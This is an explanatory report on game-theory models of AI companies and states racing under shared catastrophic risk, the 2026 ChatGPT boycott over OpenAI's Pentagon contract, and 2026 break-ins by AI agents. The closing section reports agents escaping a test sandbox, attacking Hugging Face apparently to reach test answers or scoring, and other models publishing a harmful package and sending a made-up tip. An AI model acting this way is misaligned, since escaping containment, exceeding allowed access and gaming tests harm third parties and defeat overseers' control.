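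| Case | Highest acceptable chance of disaster a year | When to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of 30 billion dollars a year | 2% | After 14 years |
| Same damage, but productivity grows by 4% a year | 0.7% | After 26 years |
| Damage of only 6 billion dollars a year | 10% | Now |
| Damage of 30 billion, but firms count a tenth of it | 20% | Now |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress is a reason to wait longer before adopting a technology, because the potential damage grows along with the technology. The best path is gradual adoption, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt too early. A rule treating every sector alike would help, but would not generally be enough to correct the problem.

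The 14 years of waiting teach people something only if the danger would become apparent in that time. As Wildavsky would have pointed out, they might learn nothing if nobody used the technology. The model's solution is close to LeCun's limited release, since the sectors where AI would do little damage adopt it first and the others observe the results. But mistakes in advertising copy may reveal very little about how the same AI would run a power station. A developer that counts only a tenth of the damage also has no reason to sell to advertisers first.

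## Models of AI companies racing under a shared risk, 2013 to 2026

A company whose AI could kill everyone would take into account far less than a tenth of the damage. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, suggests a way to put a dollar value on the rest. He values a life at 10 million dollars, somewhat less than the 13 million that regulators use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 100,000 dollars to the average American, more than the 85,000 dollars the economy produces per person in a year.

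For 340 million Americans, that comes to 34 trillion dollars. If a company worth 1 trillion dollars takes the risk, its shareholders could lose the whole company, so their expected financial loss is 10 billion dollars, about one 3,400th of the cost to Americans. The shareholders could die too, but even if a million people owned all the shares and each added 100,000 dollars for the risk to their own life, the total would be only 110 billion dollars, about a third of 1% of the cost to Americans. These figures are based on how people value small, separate risks, and people might value the chance of everyone dying together differently.

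Jones wanted to know how much a country should spend on reducing the danger. In his model, the best amount satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here s is the share of income the country spends, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 times a year's consumption. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the country should spend about 1.8% of its income. In most of Jones's fuller simulations, it should spend at least 1% every year, even if it ignores future generations. One percent of United States income is about 290 billion dollars a year, or 29 times the shareholders' expected loss. Jones also finds cases where spending isn't worthwhile, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

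An uncounted cost makes a company careless, but a company without rivals could still take its time. The models that follow add the rivals.

### Skill, safety and enmity

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

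When two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in skill, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.3, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The other team would prefer that to letting the leader win, which it values at only 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5). If enmity were 0.1, the other team would have no reason to undercut the leader, and the leader could be completely safe.

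More teams or more information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, each with a skill equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is again 0.5. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skills, the average chance is 67%, because teams cut safety most when they know they are closely matched.

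Each team in this model chooses once, so neither can slow down in response to the other.

### Tan's suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, modelled two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. He published the model in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) and revised it in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The state that deploys first (L) and the state that follows (F) can expect:

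L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI, π is the chance that it works as intended, and S is the loser's share of the prize. D is the loss each state would suffer in a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

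Suppose deploying costs 1 trillion dollars, a disaster would cost each state 50 trillion, the chance of disaster is 10%, and the winner takes everything. A state prefers leading to following once the prize is worth 1.1 trillion, but it expects to gain only if the prize is worth more than 6.7 trillion. With a prize of 3 trillion, the leader expects to lose 3.3 trillion and the follower 5 trillion, so each would rather lead. If a disaster would cost each state 100 trillion, the first threshold stays at 1.1 trillion and the second rises to 12.2 trillion. The greater danger therefore widens the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss. An article published by the Lowy Institute contrasts this with a normal market, where nobody builds a product that has a 50% chance of exploding.

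In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state survives if neither it nor its rival attacks. A more destructive war therefore makes attacking less attractive.

The danger can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of working safely and its rival's has an 80% chance, the advantage it sees in going first grows by a tenth of D, or 5 trillion dollars. Both states can think this way, though at least one must be wrong. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified racing by saying they would be more careful than their rivals.

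Tan considers two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys first, so that it no longer cancels out. To make that state as careful as society would want, the liability has to be 2D, because the disaster harms both states. In the example, that is 100 trillion dollars. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum, though a smaller one would still help. The December 2025 version used a different formula, which gave a required liability of zero when the winner takes everything. That can't be right, because the race is fiercest in that case. The other remedy is to share the prize, and in the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of it would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

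### A prize worth less than nothing

Tan's two states race at an expected loss from the start. Companies can end up doing the same when too many of them enter the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms keep racing.

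An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 trillion dollars to the winner and a catastrophe costs every firm 2 trillion. With a few firms, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the winner gains 400 billion on average (800 minus 400). With many firms, the chance is 40%, and the winner loses 200 billion on average (600 minus 800). But a firm that loses the race to an equally reckless rival loses 800 billion on average, so it would still rather win. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate".

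The same article suggests this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that slowed everyone would save them from a race they expect to lose money on. The rule could also shut out competitors, and the model gives no way to tell which motive a particular company has.

More computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. UChicago Harris reports that more computing power may improve safety when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a concentrated industry.

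### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, is among those who have argued that this is the wrong model, because a large enough danger makes it foolish to race against someone who isn't racing.

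Tan's payoffs can produce either game. The table changes only the chance of disaster. The prize stays at 3 trillion dollars and the loss from a disaster at 50 trillion. If both states race, each pays the 1 trillion dollars and has an even chance of deploying first.

| Chance of disaster | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +1.47 trillion | −0.50 trillion | −0.02 trillion |
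| 10% | 0 | −3.30 trillion | −5.00 trillion | −4.65 trillion |

If the chance of disaster is 1%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, a state should race if its rival races and wait if its rival waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if either doubts the other. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance reaches 3.8%. Above that, a state that is confident its rival will keep a promise to wait has reason to keep its own, even without the threat of punishment.

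How confident a state must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is 3 trillion dollars and the danger is 10%, the state should wait if it sees more than about a 10% chance that its rival will. If the prize is 6 trillion dollars, it needs to be 74% sure.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reached a similar result. Despite its title, it found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected harm from AGI going wrong exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas his takes the rival's acceleration as given. His comparison of leading with following assumes that somebody will deploy, so the danger cancels out. If the model also allows for neither side deploying, the danger affects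 the choice again.

The models cannot show which assumption is right, because that depends on what real rivals would do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Their answers fit a stag hunt, though neither man had to give up anything to say so.

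### When danger makes rivals stop

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled rivals who can watch and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. Progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can go on selling what it has already built. With perfect information, neither firm continues past the point where

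(∂π/∂a)/π = λ

The left side is the percentage by which a firm's profit π rises when it develops a little more of its own technology, a, and λ is the risk of disaster from developing it. If another month's work would raise profits by 2% and carries a 1.5% chance of disaster, both firms may continue. Once the monthly risk reaches 2%, a firm can stop without fear of losing its market, because its rival will see it stop and, facing the same risk, will stop too.

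If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, a firm that stops may fall far behind before the other reacts. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. When suspicion is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait until it sees the other stop. When news is fast enough, stopping becomes safe again.

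In their later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster threatens only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Two tied firms at the edge of safety would both be better off keeping to the pace of safety research when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the average yearly risk of racing, weighted to allow for its growth over time. A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's. If α − β is 8% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, profits grow 4 percentage points a year faster when both firms race than when both keep to the safe pace. In that case, the firms gain from restraint only if λ is above 4%.

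The formula does not guarantee restraint, because each firm could still be tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond.

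Greater danger thus has the opposite effect from the one in Tan's model. But firms that care only about profits hold back only when the danger is very great. At Jones's value of life, a 4% yearly risk of death costs each American $400,000 a year. In the example, two companies that trusted each other completely would still be willing to impose this risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they counted some of society's losses.

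### Three companies and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race among three companies with a rule that sets the same speed for all of them. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It always uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

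Going slower gives safety research more time to make each new level of capability less dangerous. It also means more months of exposure to the models that already exist, but in Gan's main example the extra knowledge is worth more. Each company tries to maximise

U = e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B)

H is the total danger created by all three companies, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the month in which the company finishes, and r is its discount rate, 0.25% a month. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the company's chance of winning it, and B is what the company is worth without the prize. A one-year lead over both rivals raises a company's chance of winning from a third, when all three are level, to 55%.

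Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, or about a quarter of a percentage point of risk when risks are small. The companies give up only a month's discounting, because one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. A racing company accepts the delay only if it lowers the danger from its own work by 8.3 points, 33 times as much, because the delay also reduces its chance of winning and the company counts only a third of the danger it removes.

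| | Computing power for research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the companies still finish within six years because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay them by at most a year, they finish in 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

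Gan splits the 69-point difference between the race and the common rule into a part due to the contest and a part due to danger that the companies do not count. Ending the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If the companies first have to count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a company that counts a third of the danger is three times as easily tempted by the prize.

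The contest matters less when the technology is less dangerous. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in the race at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% or 20% of that reduction, depending on the order, and 44% on average.

### One company slows down

If only one of the three companies adopts the near-halt required by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three. The reduction is smaller mainly because the other two companies create two thirds of the danger. If they carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61%. But they slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because the chance of winning the prize gives them a little less reason to hurry.

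Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In Gan's model, small steps by one company may lead rivals to slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business.

Sharing research does much better in Gan's model, provided every company publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. No company can then build a lead, so the contest disappears. Sharing also reduces what a company gains from extra work. Suppose there are three companies, and extra work by one of them would bring its own AI forward by three months and add one unit of danger for everyone. If all three work from the same published findings, that work brings the shared frontier forward by only one month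 but adds the same danger. Because the company saves a third as much time for the same danger, it slows to the pace of the common rule.

A company would have to give up its lead to take part, and it is unclear from the model why one would agree. Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Publishing safety test results would not have the same effect, because the capability research would stay secret.

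Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as before. Its audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce the chance to 4.1%. But the model does not represent the audits, so it cannot show whether they would catch a dangerous system before release.

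All these figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research and calculated how much a head start must count for them to do so. The model therefore assumes how fast AI companies race rather than predicting it. It also fails at some plausible settings. If the race takes less than about 13 months, or the danger at full speed is below about 12%, the companies would not settle on half their computing power however much a head start counted. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimates are 5% to 10%. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than general estimates because it assumes a fast race happens.

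### What the models assume about information, prizes and customers

Openness makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model and usually less dangerous in the later ones, but the models define openness differently. Armstrong and his co-authors let teams learn who is ahead before they make their only choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms see whether a rival has stopped while they can still respond. Tan expects openness to have both effects. A state that can verify that its rival is years behind can take its time, but a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

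Tan's result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If a follower can copy the leader's research and gain nearly as much, there is little reason to hurry. That may be true for a company selling office software but not for a state that fears military defeat, so a model of rival states is poor evidence about rival companies, and vice versa.

None of these models gives customers a way to punish a dangerous developer. Gan leaves sales out of the companies' goals. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, customers reward more advanced technology, and safety affects profits only by keeping the firms in business. If buyers, courts or insurers charged the company that deployed an unsafe system, the charge would fall on the leader alone, so it would not cancel out of Tan's comparison. But the charge could have only a limited effect, because a company cannot lose more than it has. In the example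 with a 10% danger, a leader that stood to lose a business worth 1 trillion dollars would wait until the prize was worth 1.2 trillion instead of 1.1 trillion. It would wait for a prize of 6.7 trillion only if it had 50 trillion to lose.

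## The ChatGPT boycott over military use, 2026

At the end of February 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT to punish its developer, OpenAI, which had just agreed to supply AI for the US military's classified networks. Hours before that agreement, the government had punished a competitor, Anthropic, for insisting on limits to military use. Protesters posted guides to closing a ChatGPT account and moving to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

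### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to develop military prototypes. OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for permission to use the companies' models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had more to lose than its rivals, because Claude was already running on classified networks, where military staff used it to analyse intelligence and plan operations.

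On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He refused to allow two uses of the company's AI. One was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He thought such weapons might one day be vital, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

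The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, and American strikes on Iran began the following day.

OpenAI said it had obtained a ban on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is looser. It permits all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic had wanted a ban that applied regardless of what the law allowed.

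OpenAI relied on technical controls to close the gap. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and staff, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need AI on the weapon itself. That argument is weaker for a drone with a dependable data link, which could use a model in the cloud. OpenAI also said the contract held the military to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if the government later relaxed them.

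### What the uninstall figures measure

American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). This is the most widely quoted figure on the boycott, and the table gives it with other American figures from the same post.

| | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | The day before |
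| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average, 28 February to 3 March | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, 28 February | +775% | The day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | −2% | The previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | +51% | The day before |

A rise of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but Sensor Tower did not publish the underlying number of uninstalls. If 50 million Americans had the app and 50,000 deleted it on an ordinary day, about 197,500 would have deleted it on 28 February. The protest would then account for 147,500 of those deletions, or 0.3% of users. Over the four days, with uninstalls at three times the usual rate, the extra losses would come to 400,000 people, or 0.8%. If 500,000 people deleted the app on an ordinary day, the four-day loss would be 8%.

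Daily users fell by only 2%, which suggests that the true loss was nearer the lower figure, although some of those who left may not have used the app every day. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by much more, 17%. But Lee compared a Sunday with the previous Monday, and many people use ChatGPT for work, so much of that fall may have been the usual weekend drop.

Uninstalls normally changed by about 9% from one day to the next, so the 295% jump shows that the reaction was real. But the percentages don't measure how many people stayed away, because someone who deletes an app can keep the account, go on paying or reinstall it a week later.

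Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that more than a million people a day were signing up that week. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

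The campaign's own numbers are weaker evidence. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the operator of the campaign's Instagram account, QuitGPT, told Axios the account had gained about 10,000 followers. QuitGPT also published counts of people who had pledged to leave ChatGPT, but nobody outside the campaign has verified them, and people can easily pledge to leave and then stay.

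ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott and 1.2 billion by late September. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but a permanent loss of even 10 million users would be hard to detect in a total that grew by 300 million. Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, so they cannot show how many of the people who left came back.

### Other reasons to leave ChatGPT

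Claude had been gaining on ChatGPT before the dispute. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before those advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. But Sensor Tower's data put it below 20th as late as 22 February, in which case the military dispute may explain more of the rise.

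ChatGPT was also losing market share to companies that were not involved in the dispute. Its share of the AI app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The market was growing, so ChatGPT could lose share while gaining users. In the same data, one in five users had more than one AI app, which made it easy to drop one.

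Some people also had political reasons. They pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. For them, the Pentagon contract may have been the last of several grievances.

ChatGPT's American downloads rose 14% on the Friday and fell 13% on the Saturday, right after OpenAI announced the deal. A year-long loss of market share does not explain such a sudden reversal. Earlier complaints probably made more people ready to leave, and the contract then prompted them to do so. Leaving was also easy because a similar product was available at no extra cost, as it had been for shoppers who gave up CFC sprays.

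### The contract changes

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses on surveillance to their deal. The new text prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including by buying commercially available personal data, which Amodei had identified as a gap in the law. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said the clauses made explicit what both sides already intended. But Altman admitted that he should not have rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports.

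OpenAI revised its contract within three days, a notable concession given that Dow had faced years of protest without changing its napalm contract. Anthropic and many commentators were also criticising OpenAI's contract, so customers were not solely responsible for the change. The revision strengthened the term on surveillance of Americans but left the published clause on autonomous weapons unchanged. Surveillance would have harmed OpenAI's American customers, whereas the people most exposed to autonomous weapons live in countries where the United States might fight. The new clauses do not protect OpenAI's many customers abroad. OpenAI may have strengthened the surveillance term because it protected some of its customers, but one episode is too little evidence to show this.

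As with Dow and napalm, the boycott could have cost OpenAI more than the contract earned. The contract brought in at most about $100 million a year. A $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription brings in $240 a year, so losing about 417,000 subscribers would offset that revenue. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, although most weekly users pay nothing.

A company also has to weigh what the government can do to it if it refuses. Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has assessed that figure. If the loss was even $1 billion, Anthropic would need more than 4 million new subscribers at $240 a year to replace the revenue. The refusal did not ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. The shares closed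 17% above the offer price on the first day.

Outsiders still cannot check OpenAI's full contract. In September Biddle published a version, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI did not publish the complete contract to settle the matter. OpenAI restated its three limits in July, and they had not changed by late November.

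### The military finds other suppliers

The Pentagon gained several suppliers after losing one. Google and OpenAI both updated their contracts, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection later signed similar ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption, because it did not depend on any one company's AI.

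The military did not change suppliers immediately. It still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military no longer used Claude for war activities or for anything else that Anthropic refused to support.

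Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. If he described the terms correctly, changing suppliers may have expanded what the military can do with commercial AI, because the contract language OpenAI published bans neither use. Whether the military has used OpenAI's models for something Claude would have refused is secret.

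People who switched to Claude were still choosing a company that did military work. Anthropic said it wanted to keep serving the armed forces, including with partly autonomous weapons, and until February its model was more deeply embedded in classified systems than ChatGPT. A boycott could reward Anthropic for its two limits, but could not show that customers wanted AI kept out of war altogether.

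### Google and Project Maven

Employees had more success at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees, about 4% of the workforce, signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

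Few companies could risk ignoring the engineers who built their AI, who were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. A chatbot user who pays nothing has much less bargaining power. Google's employees could also name the contract they wanted to end, Maven, and Google could end it at little cost because it was a tiny part of the company's business.

The project continued. Other companies took over the work, including Palantir, a data analysis firm that later helped bring Claude into classified systems. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 campaigns against uses of AI and found that success was often partial or reversible. The outcome depended partly on whether an alternative to the disputed system was available. The Google protesters stopped their employer for several years, but the Pentagon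 could turn to other companies.

On the day of Amodei's refusal, more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). They were a small fraction of the number who had signed the Maven letter, and Google still agreed to expand its military contract.

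### The Pentagon's case and the courts

The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important technology. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Dow's president had defended napalm production on similar grounds. If every supplier could impose its own ethics, the limits on the armed forces would depend on which company had the best product at the time.

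AI also creates a practical problem for the military because a model may refuse an instruction, which could lead to deaths during an operation, and its developer can change how later versions behave. A rifle works the same way after delivery whatever its maker thinks of the war. Government lawyers argued that models are so large and opaque that the military cannot inspect them as it inspects hardware.

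Amodei replied that his two exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military, and pointed out that both had applied throughout Anthropic's earlier work for the Pentagon. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, agreed that language models make too many mistakes for use in weapons, but blamed Anthropic for exaggerating what the models could do. An unreliable weapon may kill the buyer's own troops, so the Pentagon has a selfish reason to care about the limit on weapons. That reason is much weaker when the harm falls on Americans under surveillance or on foreign civilians.

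Two courts reached opposite results because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest that it feared sabotage. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

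On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, this second law does not require the company to have bad intentions, and it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to cooperate. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. That statement seems to conflict with Amodei's claim in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

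The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from their other work or from the rest of the government, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

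A victory for Anthropic would remove the penalty for setting limits, but would not require the Pentagon to accept them. Congress could impose the same limits on every supplier by law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, but which uses it has in mind is an open question.

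## AI agent break-ins of 2026: what customers, investors and rivals did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task with little human direction. The ChatGPT boycott had been about harm the military might do with AI, but these agents had already harmed another company, and the public learned within ten days that they were OpenAI's. The break-in was therefore a clear test of whether customers, investors or rivals would punish a developer for harming others.

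### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its new models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents being tested were supposed to stay in a sandbox without internet access. They got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which held data related to the test. About 700 agents took part and reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

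OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. One agent had opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, according to the blog AI Central. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata database in May.

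On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which another of its models sent a made-up tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, but the site's spam filter caught it.

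Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, but OpenAI held most of the evidence about what the agents had done. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). At the revenue reported for OpenAI in August, $100 million was less than one day's sales.

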